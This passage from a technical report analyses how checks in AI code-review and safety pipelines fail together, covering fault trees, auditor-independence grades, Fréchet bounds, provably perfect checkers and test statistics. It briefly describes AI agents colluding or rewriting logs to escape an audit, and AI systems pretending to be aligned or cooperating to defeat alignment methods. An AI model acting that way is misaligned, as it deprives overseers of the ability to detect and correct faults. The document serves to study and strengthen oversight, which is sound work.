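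The difference between multiple-choice questions and contest programs may also be real, because a well-written wrong option can attract every capable model, while a program can go wrong in many ways. For code, the evidence that better models fail more alike is therefore mixed. The evidence that separate runs of one model fail alike is much stronger.

A related problem arises when the reviewing model belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the work. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues explain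 that a judge accepts a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

Among the five checks, the same-family reviewer's 10% miss rate therefore depends on who wrote the code. If a team measured that rate on human-written bugs, the reviewer could miss far more of the bugs in the author model's code.

### What the studies do not measure

None of these studies follows real code changes through a deployed pipeline and counts the serious defects that pass every check. The tasks are short and have known answers, and Kohli warns that the correlation between judges may differ in code review. No study combines AI-written tests, a static analyser, two reviewing models and a human. Many of the tested models also have successors.

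Errors in these studies are frequent by design, because correlation is hard to estimate from rare events. Nogueira and colleagues removed problems that nearly every model solved, and Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time on the main task. A sample of 1,000 cases may contain no examples of the defects that matter most in a release pipeline.

Even a carefully measured phi might not reveal a rare kind of defect that every check misses. Suppose five checks each miss 10% of serious defects, and their misses are independent except that all five miss one kind of defect, which accounts for one in 1,000 serious defects. The share of defects that pass every check rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. Phi for any two of the checks rises only from 0 to about 0.01, while an estimate from 1,000 cases would vary by about 0.03 in either direction by chance.

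## Finding the shared causes in an AI checking pipeline

A kind of defect that every check misses can be too rare to show up in measured correlations, so a team also has to look for shared causes in the design of its pipeline. It can start by listing what each check depends on. This requires no failure data, so the team can do it before the first code change goes through.

### Listing what each check depends on

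*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI components can share: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. A second model from another vendor usually differs in part of its lineage, but its training data probably still overlaps with the first model's because vendors draw on much the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs generated by nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same errors.

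A working pipeline also has servers, records and staff in common. A practical procedure is:

1. For the author and for each check, list the specification, model family, training data, prompt, tools, host, logs, supplier and people involved.
2. Mark every item that appears under more than one check.
3. For each marked item, describe a specific failure that would make those checks miss the same defect. "Prompt" is not an event, but "the prompt tells reviewers to skip access control" is.
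4. Enter that failure as a basic event beneath every check it defeats, using the same name each time.
5. Reduce the tree and read the shortest minimal cut sets.

The list should describe what is actually running. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded. Nobody would have noticed this from the package's name and version number. They also advise against treating a component as independent when its supplier won't say what it is built from.

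Outside testers are another possible shared cause. The evaluation contractor Irregular was involved in test incidents at both Meta and Google in 2026, but this alone doesn't show that the incidents had the same cause.

### The inventory for the five checks

To fill in the list for the five-check example, suppose the author's model also wrote the tests, one service sends the changed files to both reviewing models, and one build server runs the tests and the static analyser. As before, T stands for the tests, S for the static analyser, M for the same-family model, N for the other-family model and H for the human.

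| Dependency | Failure to enter in the tree | T | S | M | N | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | W: it grants every customer access to all invoices | x | x | x | x | x |
| Model family | F: the family overlooks this kind of fault | x | | x | | |
| Training data | K: public code often contains the fault, so models accept it | x | | x | x | |
| Prompt | I: shared instructions say another team handles access control | x | | x | x | |
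| Tools | V: the file-sending service cuts off long files | | | x | x | |
| Host | R: the build server uses an old copy of the code | x | x | | | |
| Logs | L: the status record shows every automated check as passed | x | x | x | x | |
| Supplier | U: an update makes the family's models worse at this fault | x | | x | | |
| People | X: an engineer exempts the folder from scanning and AI review | | x | x | x | |

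The tests and the same-family model share six of the nine items. The two reviewing models come from different families but also share six, because the team runs them in the same way. The human shares only the specification with any other check. These counts show where to look first, but they don't measure dependence, since one shared item can cause more joint misses than the other five together.

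A mistaken specification gets past all five checks, as in the first section's example. The analyser never reads the specification, but it still misses the mistake because, as Ghanem notes, analysers check for the kinds of fault they were written to find and can't assess business rules or who should have access to what.

W. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that whoever wrote a verification program by hand and whoever configured the agent may have worked from the same mistaken specification. An inventory of software components alone would miss this shared cause, so someone who knows what the system is for has to review the specification itself.

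With the shared failures included, the tree for a missed defect becomes:

```
    (T or W or F or K or I or R or L or U)
and (S or W or R or L or X)
and (M or W or F or K or I or V or L or U or X)
and (N or W or K or I or V or L or X)
and (H or W)
```

The shortest minimal cut set is {W}, the single point failure from the first section. The next shortest is {L, H}, in which the status record wrongly shows four passes and the human overlooks the defect. Eleven more sets, such as {R, V, H}, have three members. In {R, V, H}, the build server tests old code, the file-sending service cuts off the faulty lines, and the human misses the defect. The original set of five separate misses is still on the list, below several shorter sets. The team has learned this without assigning any probabilities, and it might well repair the status record before buying a sixth check.

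Every minimal cut set except {W} includes H, so the human reviewer can be the most valuable check, but only if they judge the code independently. A reviewer who sees four passes and only skims the code also depends on the status record. The analyst would then have to enter L beneath H as well, and {L} would become a second single point of failure.

Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. He recommends that reviewers form a view before seeing the machine's verdict. If they do, the human column in the table is reasonable.

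The author belongs in the inventory because a check may be unusually bad at finding the author's own mistakes. Ghanem measures this with a coincident-failure ratio, the check's miss rate on the author's defects divided by its miss rate on defects planted from another source. If a reviewing model misses 10% of planted defects but 40% of the author's, the ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Ghanem treats it as a hypothesis that models that build, defend and test the same software fail together, and says nobody has yet measured this directly.

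Some shared items are hard to represent in the tree. Entering K under three checks means that all three miss the defect whenever K occurs. If similar training data only makes each check more likely to miss it, the tree overstates the risk, and a common-cause parameter may suit K better.

### Grading an auditor's independence

A list of shared components doesn't show who can overrule a check or tamper with its records. In September 2026 Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading an AI agent's auditor on three scales from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor, which components it shares with the audited system, and who could alter the evidence without detection. The auditor can be a person, a team or another AI agent.

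| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Components in common | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model, prompts, tools and host | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or host | The operator or the model provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a shared cloud | The provider, by inventing records before anyone signs them |
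| 3 | A regulator or other third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No shared learned component | Someone who breaks the secure hardware that vouches for the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor scores 3 for control, but if it runs the audited company's own model and relies on the agent's account of itself, its overall grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an attacker needs only one weakness, so someone who can rewrite the evidence doesn't have to corrupt the auditor as well.

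To put numbers on shared components, they use the beta factor, which also sets a floor on the risk when several reviewers share the same components:

β = γ / p

Here p is the probability that a reviewer misses a fault, and γ is the probability that a shared component makes both the reviewer and the audited agent miss it. The assigned values of β are 0.90 for grade 0, 0.70 for grade 1, 0.46 for grade 2 and 0.05 for grade 3.

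Their best-known result concerns an internal team that audits a purchasing agent with a second agent from the same model family. With p at 10% and β at 0.90, γ is 9%, and the second agent catches only about 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. They assume the team reports 60% of what it catches, so it reports about 5.9% of those faults. The audit finds none of the faults in two other classes, rewritten logs and secret coordination between the agents, because the available records would not reveal them.

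The 0.90 and the 60% are assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander call them "declared" and warn against quoting the results as detection rates for a real system. When they varied β from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the 5.9% result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The result for the other two classes stayed at zero because it depends only on the assumption about records.

The other values of β are no better supported. The 0.70 is also an assumption. The 0.46 comes from Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, which was not auditing anything. It is also the highest value that fits the panel's correlation. A model with no floor, in which difficulty varies smoothly between faults, fits equally well. The 0.05 comes from the range that IEC 61508 gives for hardware failures in electronic logic units. The model also assumes that an auditor with no shared components fails independently, although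 some faults are hard for every auditor.

Using the lowest grade as the overall grade is cautious, but it can rank audits in the wrong order. In the model, an internal team with an unrelated system and tamper-proof evidence detects at least 51.6% of faults in every class, yet gets a 1 because of its reporting line. An auditor with a 2 on every scale gets a 2, though its detection rate can fall to 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want audit reports to give all three grades. Averaging the grades would be worse, because in their model the average overstates worst-case detection in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 27% for the minimum.

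Evidence can get a top grade even if the auditor didn't see everything. If the file-sending service cuts off a long file, secure hardware can still sign an authentic record of the part that arrived. Ghanem and Al-Bander handle this separately from the grade, by requiring each important record to indicate whether the reading was complete, what it covered and what it left out.

### Comparing seven alignment techniques

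People can make the same kind of inventory for alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. In October 2025 Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- **cost**: developers are unwilling to pay for the safer method;
- **capability**: systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps;
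- **deception**: systems start pretending to be aligned early in training;
- **collusion**: AI systems cooperate to defeat the method;
- **spillover**: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour elsewhere;
- **evaluation**: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- **generalisation**: good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

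For each pair, they used the published literature to reason about whether the condition gives the technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing. They ran no experiments. The table is based on the summary table in their paper.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate answers, and training favours the better ones | Capability, deception, spillover, evaluation, generalisation |
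| AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI rates answers against written principles | The same five and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five and collusion |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, spillover, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change concepts inside the model | Deception, generalisation |
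| Iterated amplification | A human splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | Cost, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training, but they share five conditions. If a developer uses all three as layers, any one of those conditions could weaken every layer. Debate and representation engineering overlap less. The only condition that clearly applies to both is generalisation, which applies to every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai conclude that combining debate with representation engineering deserves more research, though nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

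Others could reasonably fill in the table differently. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark neither in their table. They also count capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but mark it as unclear in the table. If the table followed the text, iterated amplification would have four conditions instead of two.

The choice of conditions also affects the result. Dung and Mai deliberately picked general conditions that could apply to many techniques and left out specific ones, such as the possibility that falsehoods are easier to argue for in a debate. This makes overlap between techniques more likely. Cost also differs from the other conditions, because a technique that nobody pays for is a missing layer rather than a failed one.

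A shared condition is also weaker evidence than a shared cut set. It means only that each technique might fail under that condition. For example, two techniques could both be vulnerable to deception yet fail to stop different deceptive systems. The table is useful for deciding what to investigate, but not for deriving a beta factor. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain".

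### When a safety layer may use a learned output

Once a team knows its dependencies, it can decide which ones to allow. Engineers who build self-driving cars sometimes pair a learned driving system with a simpler safety layer whose behaviour they can prove. In one such design, Perception Simplex, the safety layer uses geometry to detect obstacles in laser measurements, and brakes if the learned system fails to detect one. The proof covers any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, provided the car stays below a calculated speed.

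Safety standards normally forbid such a layer to use learned outputs. This keeps it independent, but the car brakes for harmless obstacles because the safety layer doesn't know which lane they are in. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, propose allowing some learned outputs. They draw the whole system as a graph whose arrows show where one function depends on another and could inherit its faults. They then divide the learned functions by their position relative to the one that the safety layer monitors, in this case obstacle detection:

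- The safety layer may use an **independent** function, which has no path of arrows to or from obstacle detection. Their example is lane detection.
- It may not use an **upstream** function, which feeds obstacle detection. A fault there could mislead the detector and the safety layer together.
- They also exclude **downstream** functions, which depend on obstacle detection, because using them would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

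In the code pipeline, an analyser backs up the reviewing model. If the analyser scanned only the files on the list that the model worked from, it would break the upstream rule, because both would miss every defect in a file left off the list.

Bansal and colleagues prove that Synergistic Simplex keeps the original guarantee when obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. The proof does not cover the case where both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a system failure directly, f₂ the probability that an uncorrected obstacle fault does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both functions are faulty, the probabilities of a system failure are:

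| Design | Probability of system failure |
|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) |
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) |

Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal, but that depends on the numbers. If f₁ is 20%, f₂ is 90% and f₃ is 50%, the probability rises from 20% to 56%. The extra risk could come, for example, from a wrong lane estimate that places an obstacle in the next lane when it is straight ahead, so the car doesn't brake when Perception Simplex would have.

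The definition of independence is also weaker than the word suggests, because two functions count as independent if neither depends on the other, even if both depend on a third. In the experiments, one learned driving model performed both lane and obstacle detection, using the same camera and laser data. A fault in a shared part of that model could affect both functions, and the guarantee does not cover this case.

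The simulations were small, with ten runs per design in each situation. When an undetected obstacle stood in the car's lane, the learned system hit it every time, and neither Simplex design did. When the obstacle stood in a neighbouring lane, Perception Simplex finished one route in ten and Synergistic Simplex finished seven. Bansal and colleagues assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. The tests therefore show the benefit of using lane information but not the added risk when that information is wrong.

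### Estimating each layer given the ones before

Another way to make dependence explicit is to state what each layer needs from the one before it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for agents built on language models. Its example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it.

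A user layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules, such as not disturbing residents during rest periods. An operational layer checks whether current conditions permit the plan, and might keep the robot out of a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer controls the robot's movements and limits its speed and force. Each layer has a contract under which it provides its guarantee with a certain probability if its assumption holds. The user layer's guarantee is the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee is the functional layer's assumption.

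The probability that the whole system is safe is then

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O)

where U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional layers each keep their guarantee. This formula doesn't assume independence, because the analyst estimates each layer only from cases in which the earlier layers worked. Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are the minimum, since the information for the three judgements becomes available at different times: before the robot observes its surroundings, after it does, and while it moves.

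Unlike the five checks, these three layers must all work for the robot to be safe. The fault tree therefore has an OR gate at the top, and correlated failures make the system safer, the opposite of their effect on the five checks. If each layer fails 10% of the time, the system is safe 72.9% of the time when failures are independent and 90% of the time when they always coincide. An analyst who treats the two arrangements alike because both are called "layers" could get the effect of a shared cause backwards.

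The approach also needs data that nobody has yet. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's steps depend on its earlier ones, so standard statistical methods for independent samples don't apply. Estimation errors accumulate from layer to layer, and replacing the language model means estimating all the probabilities again. The design covers a single agent and doesn't protect against false information from other agents.

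A language model used in several layers is also a shared cause of failure. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a physical model that shares nothing with the language model. They consider using a different language model in each layer only a partial remedy, because the models share much of their training data and all work from the same plan.

They also make a mistake in handling joint failures. One formula, which they present as a lower bound on safety, adds the three layers' probabilities of success, subtracts 2, and then adds the probability of joint failure for each pair of layers. If each layer fails 10% of the time and all three always fail together, the formula gives 100%, but the system is safe only 90% of the time. The formula leaves out a correction for all three failing at once, so it overstates safety when one shared model makes every layer fail.

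## Upper bounds that do not assume independence

A team that knows nothing about how its checks depend on one another can still put an upper limit on how often they all miss the same defect. Let A be any one of the five checks. Then

P(all five miss) = P(A misses) × P(the other four miss | A misses)

P(all five miss) ≤ P(A misses), because the second factor is at most 1

A defect that gets past all five checks must get past each one, so the five together can't miss more defects than the best of them misses alone. In the five-check example, every check misses 10% of serious defects, so between 0 and 10% get past all five. Multiplying the miss rates gives one in 100,000, which is very near the bottom of that range.

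### What the miss rates alone allow

Mathematicians call these limits Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who published them in 1935. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, give them for any number of events:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Fréchet also proved that nobody can narrow this range without further information, because each end occurs under some pattern of dependence. The five checks reach the upper end if they all miss the same tenth of defects. The lower end is 0 unless the average miss rate of the five checks exceeds 80%.

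The upper bound is crude, but only one miss rate has to be right for it to hold. If a team has solid evidence that its human reviewer misses 2% of serious defects, no more than 2% can pass all five checks, even if the other four are useless. The team should choose which check to base the bound on before looking at the results, because the lowest of five uncertain estimates tends to be too low.

A majority vote has a weaker upper bound. If five checks each miss 10% of 1,000 serious defects, they make 500 misses in total. The vote passes a defect only if at least three checks miss it, which can happen for at most 166 defects. The vote could therefore let through nearly 17% of serious defects, compared with 10% for each check alone.

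The same reasoning applies to the tree that included a bypass, where 2% of changes have a serious defect and one change in 1,000 skips all the checks. Defective changes that skip the checks can't exceed 0.1% of all changes, and defective changes that pass all five checks can't exceed 10% of 2%, or 0.2%. The upper limit is therefore 0.3%, about 150 times the earlier estimate. At 50,000 changes a year, that is up to 150 serious defects released instead of one.

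Sometimes an analyst knows the direction of the dependence but not its strength. Ferson and colleagues give the example of components with similar manufacture and repair histories, which might make joint failures more likely but not less. The product of the failure probabilities is then a lower limit on the probability of joint failure, so two checks that each miss 10% of cases would both miss between 1% and 10%. Knowing the direction doesn't reduce the 10% upper limit, so it doesn't help a team show that its risk is small.

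### What data on pairs add

If all five checks miss a defect, then every pair of them misses it too, so the joint miss rate of any pair is an upper bound on the miss rate of all five. Two checks that each miss 10% of defects, with a phi of 0.39, both miss about 4.5%, as calculated earlier, which lowers the bound for all five from 10% to about 4.5%. That phi comes from Kohli's AI judges and is only an illustration here.

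Five checks form ten pairs, and the lowest joint miss rate among those pairs is an upper bound on the share of defects that all five miss. If the static analyser and the human had a phi of only 0.05, 1.45% of serious defects would get past both, and no more than that could get past all five, however alike the other three checks were. A team that can study only one pair should therefore choose the two checks it expects to differ most.

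Counting joint misses directly is safer than comparing values of phi, because the highest possible phi depends on the miss rates. Two checks that each miss 10% can have a phi of 1. If the first misses 10% and the second 2%, phi can't exceed about 0.43, and at that value the first check misses everything the second one misses. With those miss rates, a phi of 0.39 means that the first check also misses 92% of what the second one misses, compared with 45% when both miss 10%.

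Data on larger groups lower the limit further. In the table, each check misses 10% of serious defects.

| What the team has established | Upper limit for all five |
|---|---|
| The miss rates only | 10% |
| A phi of 0.39 for one pair | 4.5% |
| Independence of two checks | 1% |
| Independence of three checks | 0.1% |
| Independence of four checks | 0.01% |

The earlier example showed that the limit stays at 1% even when every pair of checks is independent. To get a much lower limit without studying larger groups of checks, a team needs a different kind of evidence about at least one check.

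### A check that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is legitimate. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe, without being certain, that its design has no faults.

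Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". A perfect system, in their sense, never suffers a critical failure from a design fault, however long it is in use. Let p be the probability that the first system, A, fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the second, B, is imperfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p × q

A and B can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B never fails. To prove the bound, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability that both fail is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B contains a flaw doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so for given values of p and q this probability is exactly p × q.

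Multiplying two miss rates gives the wrong joint miss rate because difficulty varies from defect to defect. A checker's imperfection is the same whether the current defect is easy or hard, so a miss by another check is no evidence that the checker is flawed. In terms of the difficulty function, a quantity that varies from defect to defect has zero covariance with one that is constant.

Suppose the team replaces its static analyser with a formally verified checker, one with a mathematical proof that it flags every change that breaks a stated rule. The other four checks together miss 1% of serious defects, and the team estimates a 5% chance that the checker is imperfect. The bound is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so at most one in 2,000 serious defects passes all five checks.

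The 1% has to be a measured joint miss rate for the four checks. Multiplying their individual rates would give 0.01%, but that assumes the checks are independent. Without a joint measurement, the team can use the Fréchet limit of 10% for the four, which gives a bound of 0.5%.

The 0.05% is an average over two different situations. A perfect checker lets no serious defects through, while an imperfect one may let through up to 1% of them until someone finds the flaw. For 10,000 serious defects, the average is five released, but the team faces a 95% chance of releasing none and a 5% chance of releasing about 100.

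### Doubts that affect both numbers

Nobody knows p and q exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an assessor who sees A fail in testing, wonders whether the developers understood the requirements, and then trusts B less. For the code pipeline, suppose the team thinks it equally likely that its engineers understood the access rules well or badly. If they understood them well, the four checks miss 0.1% and the checker has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If they understood them badly, the figures are 1.9% and 9%. The averages are still 1% and 5%, which multiply to 0.05%, but the average of the two products is 0.086%.

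Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some fault common to both systems defeats them both for certain. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p × q

where p and q now assume that no such fault exists. They argue that linked beliefs can come only from concerns at this higher level, such as shared mechanisms or misread requirements, so a sufficiently generous C covers them. As plausible values for a well-designed system they suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for p and one in 100 for q. The result is about two in 100,000, half of it from C. British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, and Littlewood and Rushby take C from that practice.

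A software team would find it hard to justify a C that small. If the team sees a 1% chance that everyone misunderstood the requirement, the bound for the five checks is about 1.05%, and nearly all of it comes from C. That chance would have to fall below one in 2,000 before the verified checker contributed more to the bound than C.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a rule that assumes nothing about how the beliefs are linked: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If a team is 90% confident that the four checks miss less than 1%, and 90% confident that the checker's chance of being imperfect is below 5%, it can be 80% confident that the bound is below 0.05%. This holds because the chance that at least one claim is wrong can't exceed the sum of the two doubts, which is the Fréchet limit for an OR gate. The rule gives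 no limit for the other 20%, so the team can't report 0.05% as its overall probability of failure.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study the same problem for a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". They also note that the product resolves the dependence between failures but not between beliefs.

The value of q is also difficult to support. It can be thought of as the share of imperfect checkers among all those that the same developers and methods might produce, but few teams have built enough checkers to measure that share. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for thoroughly verified software, but admit that nobody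 has experience of assessing them. In their view, a single failure in final testing invalidates the claim of perfection, and the developers then have to replace the whole channel.

### Perfect with respect to which defects?

A formally verified checker can be perfect only for the kind of defect its rule describes. Suppose the rule covers 60% of serious defects, such as those that expose one customer's data to another, and the other four checks together miss 1% of the covered defects and 1% of the uncovered ones. The covered defects then contribute at most 0.03% and the uncovered ones 0.4%, for a total of at most 0.43%. This is nearly nine times the 0.05% bound for a checker that covers everything. If all the defects that the four checks miss together fall outside the rule, the verified checker catches none of them and the bound returns to 1%.

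If the specification is wrong, the checker can miss defects even within its own class. With the mistaken invoice specification, for example, it would correctly prove that the faulty change complies. Such defects could make up the entire 1% that the other four checks miss. Littlewood and Rushby define perfection against the correct safety properties, even if the written ones differ. A proof of correctness is therefore only evidence of perfection, and the chance that the written rule is wrong must be included in q or C.

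The team also cannot use the product if the checker's rule only approximates the real requirement. For example, a rule that every invoice query must filter by account number protects customers unless several of them share an account. The checker then catches some defects and misses others, so its miss rate varies with the case. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the problem with an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. Its designers had assumed that a roll rate above 40 degrees a second could only be faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover.

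They recommend taking the rule from the top-level safety argument, because the detailed requirements for a component often contain the fault. In the code pipeline, the checker's rule could come directly from the company's privacy policy, which forbids customers from reading each other's invoices. The checker would flag a change that faithfully implements the mistaken specification, even if the other four checks all approved it.

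### Machine-checked certificates for AI output

Several groups published designs for provable checks on AI systems in 2026. The certificates in Koomullil's *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) establish that an output meets a stated condition, which Koomullil calls computational verification. They do not establish that a diagnosis or legal brief is correct, which he calls semantic verification. Each certificate contains a proof, which the proof assistant Lean 4 checks step by step, and a list of the proof's assumptions. For example, a certificate can prove that contradicted claims make up less than a set share of an answer, but a model or a person still has to judge which claims the evidence contradicts. That judgement can be wrong, especially in hard cases.

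The most favourable case is a small set of explicit rules. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint by employees of the health organisation Waymark, tests a solver on 832 synthetic sets of clinical rules, such as rules for when software may recommend a drug. The solver searches for any input that would break a given safety property and returns an example, a proof that none exists, or "unknown". It found all 612 rule sets that contained a violation, with no false alarms. Testing each rule set on 1,000 random inputs or event sequences missed 43 of the 612.

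GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, also found all 612 with no false alarms. The two performed equally well here, but only the solver is a candidate for the possibly-perfect bound, because its proofs cover every input, not just the tested ones. A reviewing model that has made no errors so far still has an unknown miss rate, which may be higher on hard defects, so that rate can't replace q.

The solver's record is weaker evidence about large systems, because the researchers established the correct answers by working through every input or reachable state, using rule sets small enough to check without a solver. During the study they also found that their verifier had briefly reported timeouts as proofs of safety. The value of q has to allow for flaws like this, and a pipeline that treats "unknown" as approval would have the same weakness by design.

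In a further test, the researchers encoded a published guideline on infants with fever. The solver proved that a faithful version never discharges a high-risk infant, for all 1,696 combinations of age and test results. When they left one blood test out of the discharge rule, the solver found a case in which the software would send home a 22-day-old with an abnormal result. Had they also left that test out of the safety property, the solver would have proved the faulty version safe. In the preprint, the researchers list the correctness of the specification and its match to a deployed system among the things they don't prove.

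Results are weaker when the stated conditions have to cover everything an agent might do. Koomullil tested certificates for agent actions in a restricted file system, where a program allowed an action only after Lean had checked its preconditions. The program blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, short of its 95% target. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The program let the rest through because the declared conditions didn't cover them.

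Free text is even harder to check. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) checked AI-written damage reports on medical devices. They used exact comparison for structured items, such as dates and serial numbers, and similarity scores for sentences. The system detected over 83% of invented structured items and 72% of invented statements. Although exact comparison is deterministic, the check as a whole still missed up to about one in six invented structured items.

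Both of these checks are known to be imperfect at catching unsafe actions or invented statements in general, so q is 100% and the product p × q is no lower than the other checks' joint miss rate. These two checks may still catch defects that all the others miss, but a team can count that benefit only by measuring the joint misses.

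## What testing can show about joint failure

The most direct way to measure joint misses is to put known serious defects through all five checks and count how many get past every one. If none does, the joint miss rate may still be above zero. The team can only calculate an upper limit on the rate, above which finding no joint misses would be surprising.

### The 3/n rule

Let p be the probability that a serious defect passes all five checks. If the team tests n defects, drawn independently from those that arise in real use, then

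P(no joint miss) = (1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed zero mortality for their operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths could still have a death rate of 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety benchmarks. AdvBench, for example, has 520 harmful prompts, so a model that responds safely to all of them has an upper limit of about 0.57% on its failure rate.

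To show a joint miss rate of one in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 defects with no joint miss. One joint miss raises the requirement to about 474,000, and two raise it to 630,000. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned control policies, also reports that the number of test runs grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the target.

Even a pipeline that meets the target will probably fail this test. If the true rate is exactly one in 100,000, the team should expect three joint misses among 300,000 defects and has only a 5% chance of seeing none. For a 90% chance of seeing no joint misses, the true rate would have to be about one in 2.8 million.

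The company in the earlier example makes 50,000 changes a year, and 2% of them have a serious defect. At 1,000 serious defects a year, it would take 300 years to collect 300,000. The company also would not know about every joint miss, because when a defect passes all five checks, nobody has noticed it yet. Testers therefore plant defects so they know where each one is.

A proof can reduce the number of tests needed to certify a system. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure probability of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion failure-free runs. It adds that if a program is proved correct for some inputs, only the rest need testing. If a verified checker were certain to catch 60% of serious defects, a team could certify an overall failure probability of one in 100,000 with 120,000 clean tests on the other 40%.

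The 3/n rule also assumes that the team chose n in advance. Suppose the team instead repairs the pipeline after every joint miss and restarts the count, stopping only when 3,000 defects in a row produce no joint misses. Even if the repairs leave the joint miss rate at one in 1,000, the team will eventually get such a run, after about 19,000 defects on average.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on the probability that the next session reveals a new kind of failure. It focuses on new kinds because a developer can repair or prepare for those already seen. The limits remain valid however often the developer looks at the results before deciding to stop. The statistician I. J. Good's classic estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions.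 If 12 kinds have each appeared once in 10,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.12%. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the new limits were lower than a standard limit that is valid only at one preset time. The method still needs a person or program to recognise each failure when it happens.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software such as flight controls, for which engineers may require a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. That is about one failure every ten billion hours, so a test of one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

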